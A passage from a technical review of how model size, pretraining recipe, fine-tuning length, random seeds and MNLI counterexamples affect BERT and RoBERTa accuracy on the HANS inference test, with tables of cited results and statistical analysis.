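| | BERT | RoBERTa | Difference between recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 43.5% | 76.8% | 33.3 points |
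| Large | 68.0% | 92.4% | 24.4 points |
| Difference between sizes | 24.5 points | 15.6 points | 48.9 points in total |

The total gain from BERT-base to RoBERTa-large is 48.9 points, but the split between size and recipe depends on which is changed first. Increasing the size first adds 24.5 points, and then changing the recipe adds 24.4. Changing the recipe first adds 33.3 points, and then increasing the size adds 15.6. Averaged over the two orders, size accounts for about 20 points and the recipe for about 29.

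The routes give different results because the gains from size and recipe overlap by 8.9 points. Size adds fewer points for RoBERTa than for BERT, but RoBERTa-base has only 23.2 points left to gain. Going to the large model removes 67% of RoBERTa's errors, compared with 43% of BERT's, so the smaller gain in points does not show that size matters less for RoBERTa.

The division also changes with the test and the fine-tuning. The table below applies the same averaging to other results for these four models:

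| Results | Gap between BERT-base and RoBERTa-large | Share from size | Share from recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandel and colleagues, lexical-overlap non-entailment | 48.9 points | 41% | 59% |
| Bandel and colleagues, mean of both halves | 43.3 points | 36% | 64% |
| Tu and colleagues, all of HANS | 14.6 points | 41% | 59% |
| *Generalization in NLI*, all of HANS, standard program | 26.0 points | 48% | 52% |
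| *Generalization in NLI*, all of HANS, own program | 13.1 points | 50% | 50% |

In each case the recipe accounts for at least about half of the gap, and size for at least a third. More precise figures would not be very meaningful. The shares also depend on when fine-tuning stops. After one epoch, for example, RoBERTa-large leads RoBERTa-base by 72 points on the lexical-overlap non-entailment pairs, instead of 16.

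This division describes four particular models and doesn't measure causes. The size differences are easier to interpret than the recipe differences because the pretraining text is the same within each family. Even so, a large model has twice as many layers as a base model, is wider, has about three times as many parameters, and does more computation at every pretraining step. The recipe differences include everything that separates RoBERTa from BERT, so the recipe's 29 points don't estimate the effect of more text alone.

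### Whether larger models are better at learning from rare cases

Bandel and colleagues speculate that size helps because larger models already handle rare cases better when pretraining ends, which would help them learn from the few MNLI pairs that contradict the heuristic. To look for signs of this before fine-tuning, they tested the models on sentences to which other language models assign high or low probability.

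They took 3,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles that were newer than the models' pretraining text. Three sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model that predicts the next word, assigned each sentence a probability. The top fifth formed the probable group and the bottom fifth the improbable group. The test then hid each word piece in turn and recorded the probability that BERT or RoBERTa gave to the correct one. For a sentence $W$ with $n$ word pieces, the usual summary of these probabilities is the perplexity:

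$$\text{PPL}(W) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid \text{the rest of } W)\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction, and a perplexity of 10 is roughly like choosing among ten equally likely options each time. The results were:

| Model | Probable sentences | Improbable sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 13.9 | 75.6 |
| BERT-mini | 5.6 | 31.7 |
| BERT-medium | 3.2 | 16.0 |
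| BERT-base | 2.5 | 11.2 |
| BERT-large | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 2.4 | 14.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2.2 | 9.4 |

From base to large, perplexity on improbable sentences falls by 15% for BERT and 33% for RoBERTa, but on probable sentences it falls by only 4% and 8%. This is consistent with the extra size helping mainly with unusual material.

The small BERTs fit the explanation less well. From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, perplexity on improbable sentences falls by 79%, but mean accuracy on the lexical-overlap pairs rises by 2 points. From BERT-base to BERT-large, perplexity falls by 15% and mean accuracy rises by more than 22 points. Perhaps predicting rare text helps on HANS only once a model does it well enough, but the perplexities don't explain why that threshold would lie between BERT-base and BERT-large.

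The contrast between the two groups of sentences also depends on whether we compare perplexity or its logarithm. The base models' perplexity on probable sentences is already close to the minimum of 1, so it has little room to fall. Pretraining minimises the logarithm of perplexity, and by that measure BERT improves by about 4% on probable sentences and 7% on improbable ones, while RoBERTa improves by about 10% and 15%. Since the published perplexities have only one decimal place, rounding alone could produce the difference for BERT.

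A more basic difficulty is that improbable sentences and MNLI counterexamples are rare in different ways. A Wikipedia sentence may be improbable because it contains an obscure name, whereas a counterexample can consist of ordinary sentences and be rare because its premise and hypothesis overlap heavily but its label is not entailment. Models that predict obscure words well might also learn quickly from unusual labels, but the experiment measures only how well they predict the words.

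A stronger test would compare models of the same size that differ in perplexity. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT-base 25 times for *The MultiBERTs* and released 28 copies saved at different points in each of five runs. Fine-tuning these copies on MNLI would show whether lower perplexity on improbable sentences predicts higher HANS accuracy when size is constant.

The broader claim that size helps through pretraining has better support. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of BERT and fine-tuned each version on MNLI for 20 epochs, starting from either pretrained or random weights. They studied a different shortcut, predicting contradiction when the hypothesis contains a word such as "no" or "never", which is usually correct. The shortcut fails on entailments whose hypothesis contains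 such a word, which make up 0.7% of their training pairs. Larger pretrained models made fewer errors on such pairs, but size made almost no difference for models that started from random weights.

It is unclear whether the same holds for the overlap heuristic. The negation exceptions are at least seven times as common in training as full-overlap counterexamples, and none of these studies compared several sizes of unpretrained BERT on HANS.

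### One pretraining run per size

The HANS comparisons between BERT sizes also use only one pretraining run per size, so some of BERT-large's lead may be due to chance. Sellam and colleagues cite earlier work that found substantial differences on tests like HANS between models that had the same architecture but were pretrained separately.

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, though they measured accuracy on MNLI, not HANS. They pretrained five sizes of BERT, from mini to large, ten times each, and fine-tuned every copy five times. BERT-large beat BERT-mini by 10 points on MNLI overall but did worse on at least 4% of the pairs. Some of these pairs had wrong or debatable labels, but others were labelled correctly, so greater size doesn't help with every kind of pair.

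Zhong and colleagues also found that models with similar MNLI accuracy can differ on many individual pairs. Two BERT-base models from different pretraining runs disagreed on 10.6% of the MNLI development pairs, although overall accuracy varied by only about 0.2 points between runs. The researchers released all their models, so testing these on HANS would be the most direct way to separate the effect of size from chance variation between pretraining runs.

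Newer model families haven't had an equivalent test with the full MNLI training set. Gupta and colleagues' published results for T5 and OPT are too selective to serve as one. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025), the most recent comparison by size, covers models with up to 32 billion parameters but fine-tunes them on only 128 MNLI pairs. After this fine-tuning, the models score between 51% and 62% on HANS.

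## Length of fine-tuning and differences between random seeds

Most comparisons of model size and pretraining recipe fix the number of epochs in advance, which hardly matters for MNLI accuracy but can affect HANS accuracy. Tu and colleagues tested BERT-base after every epoch and found that its MNLI accuracy levelled off at around epoch 3, while its HANS accuracy kept rising until around epoch 10. The pretrained model and the training pairs stayed the same, so longer training was enough to raise the HANS score.

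They also tracked the training loss on the counterexamples separately, this time defining them as non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap. The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, so it approaches zero only as that probability approaches 1. The loss took more than 15 epochs to approach zero on the counterexamples, longer than on the training set as a whole.

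Accuracy on counterexamples in the MNLI development set, which the model never trains on, levelled off at around epoch 10, as HANS accuracy did. The model must therefore have learned something general from the counterexamples in the training set as well as memorising them. Memorisation may explain why the training loss kept falling from epoch 10 to 15 while accuracy on new pairs did not improve.

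With longer training, loss on the development set rose but accuracy stayed about the same. Researchers often stop early because they expect long training to hurt accuracy on new examples, but here stopping after three epochs lowered HANS accuracy and did not improve MNLI accuracy.

Choosing a checkpoint by its MNLI accuracy is risky because the MNLI curve is so flat after epoch 3 that this rule picks an early or a late epoch almost by chance. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) measured the effect for BERT-base in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*. They chose checkpoints either by MNLI accuracy or by accuracy on 80% of HANS, then tested both choices on the other 20%. Choosing by HANS raised average accuracy from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation between runs stayed at about 1.5 points.

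### Why the model fits rare pairs late

The delay may arise because counterexamples contribute very little to the average loss that training minimises, though Tu and colleagues did not test this. By their count, which is on the high side, MNLI has 727 non-entailment pairs with full overlap, or one in every 540 pairs. With 32 pairs per training step, the model sees one about every 17 steps. In between, it sees more full-overlap entailments, which push it towards predicting entailment.

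Suppose a model can detect full overlap but can't yet tell which of these pairs are entailments. If a share $q$ of them are, its best strategy is to give "entailment" a probability of $q$ every time. Its average loss on these pairs is then

$$H(q) = -q \ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

For MNLI, $q$ is about 0.9, which gives a loss of 0.33. But full-overlap pairs make up only about 0.6% of the training set, so a perfect rule for separating them would lower the average loss by 0.002. With three times as many counterexamples, the reduction would still be below 0.005. A model that guesses among the three labels starts with a loss of 1.1, so learning almost anything else in MNLI reduces the loss more. Once the model classifies the common pairs correctly and confidently, they stop changing its weights much, and the counterexamples account for a larger share of the updates.

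In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) looked for the same sequence inside the model. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, reproduced the late improvement on HANS, and then removed parts of the network while trying to preserve its predictions. The relevant parts here are attention heads, the units that carry out attention. BERT-base has 144 of them.

With 70% of their prunable parts removed, the models still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI but failed on almost every type of HANS non-entailment the team tested. Nine attention heads remained in every reduced network, and four of them mainly linked words that occur in both sentences. The same nine were already present just before HANS accuracy began to rise. As it rose, the part of the network needed to match the full model on HANS kept growing, while the part needed for MNLI stayed about the same size.

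BERT apparently learns to detect word overlap first and adds more attention heads later. The later heads depend on the early ones. When Bhaskar and colleagues disabled three of the nine early heads in the full model, accuracy on pairs that swap subject and object fell from 87% to 4%, while MNLI accuracy fell by only 3 points. This makes sense because a model has to match the repeated words before it can compare their roles. They found a similar pattern in RoBERTa and GPT-2, but warned that models with 7 billion parameters or more might learn differently.

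### One epoch compared with six

The larger models reach this later stage sooner. Bandel and colleagues measured the following accuracies on the lexical-overlap part of HANS after a single epoch:

| Model | MNLI | Entailment | Non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% |
| BERT-large | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% |

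Fine-tuning for six epochs instead of one raised accuracy on MNLI by at most 1.5 points, but it raised RoBERTa-base's accuracy on HANS's non-entailment pairs by 67 points. RoBERTa-large was more accurate on these pairs after one epoch than RoBERTa-base was after six (76.8%). Part of the larger model's apparent advantage is therefore that it learns faster, and the smaller model can make up much of the difference with more training.

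This changes how much of the gap between BERT-base and RoBERTa-large comes from size and how much from the recipe. After one epoch, the gap is 77.8 points. When size changes first, it adds 24.0 points and the recipe then adds 53.8. In the opposite order, the recipe adds 6.1 and size adds 71.7. Averaged over the two orders, size accounts for about 48 points and the recipe for about 30.

The same calculation at six epochs gave about 20 points for size and 29 for the recipe. The recipe's contribution barely changes, while that of size falls by more than half, so size appears to matter more than the recipe after one epoch but less after six. The conclusion also depends on the number of epochs if we use the mean of entailment and non-entailment accuracy, since size accounts for 56% of the gap in that mean after one epoch and 36% after six.

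The length of fine-tuning also changes how model size and pretraining combine. After six epochs, their gains overlap slightly. After one epoch, a larger BERT and a base-size RoBERTa each get less than 30% of the non-entailment pairs right, but a larger RoBERTa gets 81%.

The one-epoch models are snapshots from six-epoch runs. Bandel and colleagues lowered the learning rate steadily over each run, so after one epoch it was still close to 90% of its peak. A run planned for one epoch would end with a much lower learning rate and might give different results.

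### BERT-base rejects more pairs without telling them apart

After six epochs, BERT-base still barely distinguishes entailment pairs from non-entailment pairs. Its accuracy on non-entailment pairs rose from 3.6% after one epoch to 43.5% after six, but its accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 97.3% to 62.0%.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates two things that could produce such a change. A model can become more willing to reject pairs in general, or it can get better at telling the two kinds apart. The usual measure of telling them apart is

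$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(E) - \Phi^{-1}(1-N)$$

where $E$ and $N$ are the accuracies on entailment and non-entailment pairs, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The value is 0 if the model answers "entailment" equally often for both kinds, and about 2 if it gets 84% of each right. Bandel and colleagues' medians give these values:

| Model | "Entailment" answers, epoch 1 | "Entailment" answers, epoch 6 | $d'$, epoch 1 | $d'$, epoch 6 |
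|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 97% | 59% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| BERT-large | 82% | 57% | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 95% | 61% | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 59% | 54% | 3.8 | 4.1 |

BERT-base and RoBERTa-base both go from nearly always answering "entailment" to doing so about 60% of the time. RoBERTa-base mostly changes answers that were wrong, and its entailment accuracy drops by only 1.4 points. BERT-base changes correct and wrong answers at almost the same rate. Six epochs of fine-tuning therefore reduce BERT-base's reliance on the heuristic but barely improve its ability to tell entailment from non-entailment, at least on this part of HANS.

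The measure also qualifies the result that BERT-large beats RoBERTa-base after one epoch. BERT-large rejects more of the non-entailment pairs, but it also rejects more of the entailments, and RoBERTa-base has the higher $d'$. RoBERTa-base may already have had some of the relevant information and needed further training to act on it. (These values are approximate, because $d'$ is very sensitive to accuracies near 100% and the medians may come from different runs.)

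BERT-base sometimes does better than this after longer training. Tu and colleagues' BERT-base averaged 75.8% on the same part of HANS, more than it could have scored by rejecting pairs at random. The longer runs may partly explain this result, but Tu and colleagues also used different software.

### A hundred runs of the same model

Two runs with identical settings can also differ widely. For their 100-run study of BERT-base, McCoy and colleagues changed only the order of the training pairs and the starting weights of the small output layer. Every run began from the same pretrained checkpoint and lasted three epochs. MNLI accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On the non-entailment pairs in HANS, the results were:

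| Part of HANS | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |
| Subsequence | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 points |
| Constituent | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 points |

Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs that swap subject and object, but never exceeded 4% on passive sentences. Chance therefore matters most for sentences that BERT-base can sometimes handle. The 16% accuracy on lexical-overlap pairs in the original HANS paper is only one standard deviation below the mean.

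Other pretrained models show the same instability. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another pretrained model from 2019, in base and large sizes with ten seeds each. For all six models, the standard deviation across seeds was roughly 4 to 11 times as large on HANS as on MNLI. For ESIM it was about half as large on HANS as on MNLI, probably because a model that nearly always answers "entailment" gets almost the same HANS score with every seed.

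A test with 30,000 pairs ought to give precise results, but it doesn't when a model's answers rise and fall together. If $C_i$ is 1 when a run gets pair $i$ right and 0 otherwise, the variance of accuracy over $N$ pairs is

$$\text{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \text{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\text{Cov}(C_i, C_j)$$

The first term is the variance that would remain if the pairs were independent. For BERT on HANS, that variance would give a standard deviation of 0.10 points. The actual standard deviation was 1.51 points, so nearly all the variance comes from the second term. Zhou and colleagues traced the correlations between pairs to the templates. A run that gets one pair from a template right tends to get the others right too. Accuracy on the 30,000 pairs therefore varies between runs as much as it would on about 130 independent pairs. For the 9,815 pairs in the MNLI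 development set, the same calculation gives about 5,500.

Some of this variation is hard to see in an overall HANS score. The lexical-overlap non-entailment pairs are one sixth of the test, so a 50-point difference on those pairs changes the overall score by only about 8 points.

For each model, all these runs start from the same pretrained checkpoint. McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating the pretraining would add more variation, and Sellam and colleagues later confirmed this by pretraining BERT-base repeatedly. Two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint gave the same answer on 88% of HANS non-entailment pairs, compared with 82% for two models from different pretraining runs. Even 100 fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint therefore understate how much the results of BERT's pretraining recipe can vary.

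### Separate regions of the loss surface

McCoy and colleagues guessed that fine-tuning can end in many different solutions that fit MNLI about equally well. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested this idea on the same 100 models. They treated each model's weights as a point on a surface whose height is the loss. For two models with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, they measured the MNLI loss at points along the straight line between them:

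$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

If the loss stays low along the whole line between two models, they lie in the same basin of the loss surface, and if it rises partway, a barrier separates them. The team took the five models with the best accuracy on lexical-overlap non-entailments and the five with the worst. Lines between models in the same group had low loss, but lines from one group to the other tended to cross a barrier. This happened even though the team measured the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs, where all ten models do well.

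They then grouped all 100 models by the barriers between them. The smaller group had 12 models, which averaged 9.6% on these non-entailment pairs, and the larger group averaged 30.1%. The groups' MNLI accuracy differed by only half a point. Group membership explains about 30% of the variance in HANS accuracy across the 100 runs, and most of the variation is within the larger group.

Neither group solves HANS. Models that did well on the constituent non-entailments tended to be in the smaller group. Juneja and colleagues suggest that these models largely ignore sentence structure, so they are less likely to be misled when the hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise. Models in the larger group seem to use structure, though often only to follow a different heuristic.

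Training longer may not help a run that can't leave a bad region. Juneja and colleagues studied this on Quora Question Pairs, a paraphrase dataset on which models also fell into two groups. During fine-tuning, some poor models near the boundary moved towards the better group, but those near the centre of the poor group moved further in. So even when the median improves with training, as Bandel and colleagues found, some runs may never improve. But the paraphrase runs lasted only three epochs, and Juneja and colleagues didn't track the MNLI models in this way, so it is unclear whether ten epochs on MNLI would be enough for poor runs to leave the bad region.

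RoBERTa's runs formed no clear groups and did much better than BERT's on the lexical-overlap pairs, although the barriers between them were about as high. Its pretraining may make fine-tuning less likely to end in a poor region. However, removing the split between groups is not enough to improve HANS accuracy much. When the team trained BERT's output layer alone before fine-tuning the whole model, the barriers shrank and the groups largely disappeared, but HANS accuracy changed only slightly.

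### Differences between training programs

Averaging over seeds removes variation between seeds but leaves any effect of the training software. In *Generalization in NLI*, BERT-base averaged 54% on HANS over 3 runs with one program (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69% over 16 runs with the team's own program (standard deviation 4 points), so seeds can't plausibly explain the difference. Both programs used the same optimiser and similar learning rates. The team suggested that batch size may explain why its own program gave more variable results, but did not isolate the cause of the higher average.

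Other models were less sensitive to the choice of program. Switching to the team's own program added 6 points for BERT-large, 5 for RoBERTa-base and 2 for RoBERTa-large. The switch therefore cut RoBERTa-base's lead over BERT-base from 19 points to 9. Any estimate of how much RoBERTa's recipe adds depends heavily on how well the BERT baseline happened to train.

HANS results can still differ between studies that use the same published settings. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) used the settings of the 100-run study and averaged ten seeds. MNLI accuracy was 84% in both studies, but HANS accuracy was 52% in the 2025 study and 57% in the earlier one. The 2025 models answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS, which implies they got about 7% of the non-entailment pairs right, compared with 15% in the earlier study.

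BERT-base's accuracy on lexical-overlap non-entailments has a standard deviation of 12 points across runs, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 17 points ($12\sqrt{2}$). A 20-point gap between single runs of two models is therefore weak evidence that one model is better. Averaging 16 runs of BERT-base reduces the standard error to 3 points. The overall gap between BERT-base and RoBERTa-large is too large to be explained by this variation.

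The ranking of RoBERTa-base and BERT-large is much less certain. RoBERTa-base led by 2.7 points in Tu and colleagues' study. In *Generalization in NLI*, it led by 1.1 points with the standard program, but BERT-large led by 0.1 with the team's own program. For DeBERTa, T5 and newer models, nobody seems to have published enough repeated MNLI runs to show whether their HANS scores are more stable.

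## Removing or up-weighting the counterexamples already in MNLI

During long fine-tuning, BERT improves on HANS at about the same time as it learns the rare MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic. The timing suggests that these pairs cause the improvement but doesn't prove it. Researchers have tested the link by removing such pairs from the training set and by giving them more weight.

### How many counterexamples MNLI contains

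McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs that fit each of their three heuristics and split them by label:

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Share that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 10.8% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 5.3% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 5.5% |

The heuristics are nested, so each row includes the pairs in the rows below it. The 261 counterexamples make up about one in 1,500 of all MNLI pairs, but about one in nine of the pairs with full overlap.

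A model can learn little about sentence structure from many of the 261 counterexamples. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care → I care". A model can get these right with a second shortcut, predicting contradiction whenever only the premise has a negation, and still rely on overlap for all other pairs. That leaves 128 counterexamples, or about one in 3,000 MNLI training pairs. Some of those may have the wrong label. If crowdworkers mislabelled 2% of the full-overlap entailments, more than 40 of the 261 would be mistakes.

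Tu and colleagues' count of 727 is nearly three times as high. Both teams describe the same condition, so the difference probably comes from how they split and matched words. For example, "school" in a premise doesn't match "school." at the end of a hypothesis if the full stop stays attached, and "didn't" in a premise matches "did" in a hypothesis only if the program splits contractions. Looser matching would also find more full-overlap entailments, so it would be wrong to compare the 727 with McCoy and colleagues' 2,158.

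About 85% of the 727 counterexamples are of the lexical-overlap type, which leaves about 110 for the subsequence and constituent types combined.

### Removing pairs with high overlap

Tu and colleagues ranked all the neutral and contradiction pairs in MNLI by overlap, deleted increasing numbers of them, starting with those with the highest overlap, and fine-tuned their models on the rest of the training data. As a control, they deleted the same number of training pairs at random.

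Random deletion left HANS accuracy unchanged. Targeted deletion lowered it for every model, and deleting more pairs lowered it further. With 6.4% of the training set deleted, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50%, no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the others.

On the full training set, the pretrained models had averaged between 62.5% (BERT-base) and 77.1% (RoBERTa-large), so the deletion removed most of the advantage of larger models and richer pretraining. If pretraining alone enabled RoBERTa to reject bad inferences, it should have kept that advantage. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps models generalise from rare patterns in the fine-tuning data, but doesn't let them handle patterns missing from it. RoBERTa-large's slightly better result is consistent with a small direct effect of pretraining.

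The test is less precise than this conclusion suggests. Deleting 6.4% of the pairs removes about 25,100, which is 35 times the number of counterexamples (727). So in about 97% of the deleted pairs, the hypothesis must contain at least one word that the premise lacks. Rajaee and colleagues give an example from SNLI in which the premise is "Two men in wheelchairs are reaching in the air for a basketball" and the hypothesis begins "Two women in wheelchairs...". Eleven of the twelve hypothesis words match, but "women" makes the hypothesis false. HANS contains no pairs like this, but they may still train a model to compare similar sentences carefully.

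Targeted deletion also makes high overlap a better predictor of entailment than it was in the original MNLI, because it removes nearly a tenth of all non-entailment pairs, all from the high-overlap end. A model might then fail HANS because it has lost useful examples or because overlap has become a more reliable shortcut in the training set. The random control can't separate these explanations, since it leaves the relation between overlap and label unchanged.

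Two more versions of the experiment would help, one deleting only the 727 full-overlap pairs and one deleting only the remaining 24,400. Neither seems to have been published for HANS, and nobody appears to have repeated the original deletion test on models newer than RoBERTa.

### Multi-task training and a more exact removal test

Tu and colleagues did remove exact counterexamples in a related experiment on multi-task training. Here a model learns several datasets at once, with one shared pretrained network and a separate output layer for each dataset. Alongside MNLI, they used three others:

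- SNLI, with 549,000 inference pairs.
- Quora Question Pairs (QQP), with 364,000 pairs of questions labelled as paraphrases or not.
- PAWS, with 60,000 pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning.

The extra data raised BERT-base's HANS accuracy from 62.5% to 68.2%, while its MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 83.7%. RoBERTa's HANS accuracy fell, from 74.1% to 72.8% for RoBERTa-base and from 77.1% to 75.7% for RoBERTa-large. Tu and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa already generalises well enough from the counterexamples in MNLI. If so, related labelled data and richer pretraining partly substitute for each other, though BERT-base with all the extra data still scored below RoBERTa-base without it.

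If the gains come from better use of MNLI's counterexamples, they should be largest on the lexical-overlap part of HANS, which most of the counterexamples resemble. These are the gains on each part, in points:

| Change | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, adding the related datasets | 13.7 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| From BERT-base to RoBERTa-base, MNLI only | 12.7 | 11.2 | 10.9 |

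The multi-task gain closely fits the prediction. Tu and colleagues say that RoBERTa's gain is also mainly on lexical overlap, but in percentage points it is spread almost evenly across the three parts of HANS. It looks more concentrated as a share of BERT's errors, since RoBERTa makes 52% fewer errors than BERT on the lexical-overlap part and about a quarter fewer on each of the others. Even so, RoBERTa improves considerably on sentence types for which MNLI has very few counterexamples.

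The team then left out one extra dataset at a time. BERT-base's HANS accuracy fell by 5.0 points without QQP, 3.6 without PAWS and 1.3 without SNLI. They take this as evidence that PAWS, which was designed so that shortcuts fail, is not much more useful than ordinary data. But PAWS supplies only 6% of the added pairs, so it appears to help far more per pair than QQP. The results are also noisy, with a standard deviation across runs of more than 3 points when QQP or PAWS is left out.

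The exact removal test used paraphrase identification instead of HANS. The team trained BERT-base on QQP as the main task, with MNLI among the extra datasets, and tested it on PAWS pairs built from Quora questions. A counterexample here is a pair of questions that contain the same words but are not paraphrases.

| Pairs removed | Accuracy on PAWS |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| 228 counterexamples from QQP | 38.2% |
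| 228 random pairs from QQP | 44.3% |
| 727 counterexamples from MNLI | 44.3% |
| 727 random pairs from MNLI | 45.0% |

BERT-base trained on QQP alone scored 36.1%. Deleting 228 of 364,000 pairs therefore removed most of the benefit of multi-task training, while deleting random pairs did little. This design avoids the main flaw of the HANS test, because the deleted pairs are few and all of them are true counterexamples. The result makes it more plausible that a few hundred pairs also matter for HANS, although paraphrase detection is a different task. The small effect of removing the 727 MNLI pairs isn't evidence against this, since MNLI was only an extra dataset here.

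### Training again on forgettable pairs

The opposite approach is to give counterexamples more influence. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, looked for them without measuring overlap. They trained a simple model on MNLI for five epochs and recorded which training pairs it got right after each epoch. They call a pair "forgettable" if the model never gets it right, or gets it right and later gets it wrong.

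Their simplest model averages the word vectors in each sentence, ignoring word order. It scored only 64.0% on MNLI and had 63,390 forgettable pairs, 16% of the training set. In MNLI as a whole, entailment pairs share more words than other pairs, but among these forgettable pairs they share fewer. The forgettable pairs therefore include an unusually high proportion of counterexamples to the overlap heuristic, along with many pairs that are difficult for other reasons.

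The team fine-tuned BERT-base on all of MNLI for three epochs, then on the forgettable pairs alone for three more at a lower learning rate. HANS accuracy rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, and MNLI accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. When the second stage used the same number of random pairs instead, HANS accuracy reached only 63.6%, so extra training can't explain the gain. The method also raised XLNet-large's HANS accuracy from 76.1% to 83.1%.

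BERT's own forgettable pairs were less useful, giving 68.9%. There were only 17,748 of them, but the simple model's pairs still worked better when Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues cut that larger set to the same size. A weak model's mistakes may be a better guide to counterexamples because such a model can do little except follow superficial cues.

The second stage may mostly change when BERT answers "entailment". Before this stage, BERT could already separate HANS entailments from non-entailments to some extent, but only if the researchers set a very high probability threshold for "entailment". Afterwards, the usual 50% threshold worked best.

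### Removing counterexamples from the second stage

Rajaee and colleagues repeated this method in 2022 with base-size BERT and RoBERTa, using about 66,000 forgettable pairs. They then removed the counterexamples from the second stage, leaving out 782 non-entailment pairs with full overlap in one version and 6,350 with at least 80% overlap in another. The last column below gives $d'$, a measure of how well a model separates the two kinds of HANS pair, calculated here from the average accuracies.

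| Model | Second stage | Entailment | Non-entailment | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | None | 98.5% | 29.3% | 1.6 |
| BERT-base | All forgettable pairs | 91.8% | 55.9% | 1.5 |
| BERT-base | Without the 782 | 93.2% | 50.3% | 1.5 |
| BERT-base | Without the 6,350 | 93.5% | 51.1% | 1.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | None | 98.5% | 48.2% | 2.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | All forgettable pairs | 88.1% | 69.7% | 1.7 |
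| RoBERTa-base | Without the 782 | 92.1% | 66.1% | 1.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | Without the 6,350 | 95.9% | 60.8% | 2.0 |

The second stage raises non-entailment accuracy by more than 20 points for both models, but it doesn't raise $d'$. The models reject more pairs without getting better at distinguishing entailment from non-entailment. This agrees with Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' finding about the threshold. However, a single $d'$ for thirty sentence templates is only a rough summary.

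Rajaee and colleagues conclude that counterexamples are not the main reason the method works. Most of the gain survives without them. BERT keeps about 80% of its improvement on non-entailment pairs whether the 782 or the 6,350 counterexamples are removed, while RoBERTa keeps 83% without the 782 and 59% without the 6,350.

But the 782 counterexamples account for a fifth of BERT's gain, though they make up only about 1% of the second-stage data. When the team instead removed 1,801 entailment pairs with low overlap, BERT's non-entailment accuracy fell by only half a point. Overall HANS accuracy hides some of the effect. Removing the 6,350 pairs lowers RoBERTa's overall score only from 78.9% to 78.4%, because its accuracy falls 9 points on non-entailments but rises 8 points on entailments.

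This result doesn't necessarily contradict Tu and colleagues' removal test, because the two experiments removed the counterexamples at different stages. Tu and colleagues deleted them before fine-tuning, so their models never trained on them. Rajaee and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on all of MNLI for three epochs, including the counterexamples, and left those pairs out only in the second stage. Both results could hold if a model needs some high-overlap non-entailments during fine-tuning, after which training on other difficult pairs can make it less likely to predict "entailment". Neither team removed the same pairs from both stages, which would test this directly.

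The number of deleted pairs also differs greatly. Rajaee and colleagues found 782 full-overlap counterexamples in a sixth of MNLI, more than Tu and colleagues found in all of it, so the two teams must have matched words differently.

### Training without the easy pairs

Fine-tuning BERT-base on only the difficult pairs works badly, even though it removes the easy pairs, which include most of those that support the heuristic. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned the model on only the 63,390 forgettable pairs and got 68.2% on MNLI and 55.4% on HANS. With the same number of random pairs, they got 79.9% on MNLI and 51.8% on HANS.

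Fine-tuning on only BERT's own 17,748 forgettable pairs lowered accuracy to 49.6% on MNLI and 37.9% on HANS. Always giving the same answer scores 50% on HANS, so this model answered "entailment" more often for non-entailments than for entailments. It had apparently learned something close to the opposite of the overlap heuristic.

*Generalization in NLI* tried a more gradual version in 2021. For every training pair, the team recorded the probability the model gave to the correct label after each epoch. They called a pair hard if this probability stayed low and ambiguous if it varied a lot. They then trained on a sample of easy pairs for two epochs, then on different amounts of hard or ambiguous ones.

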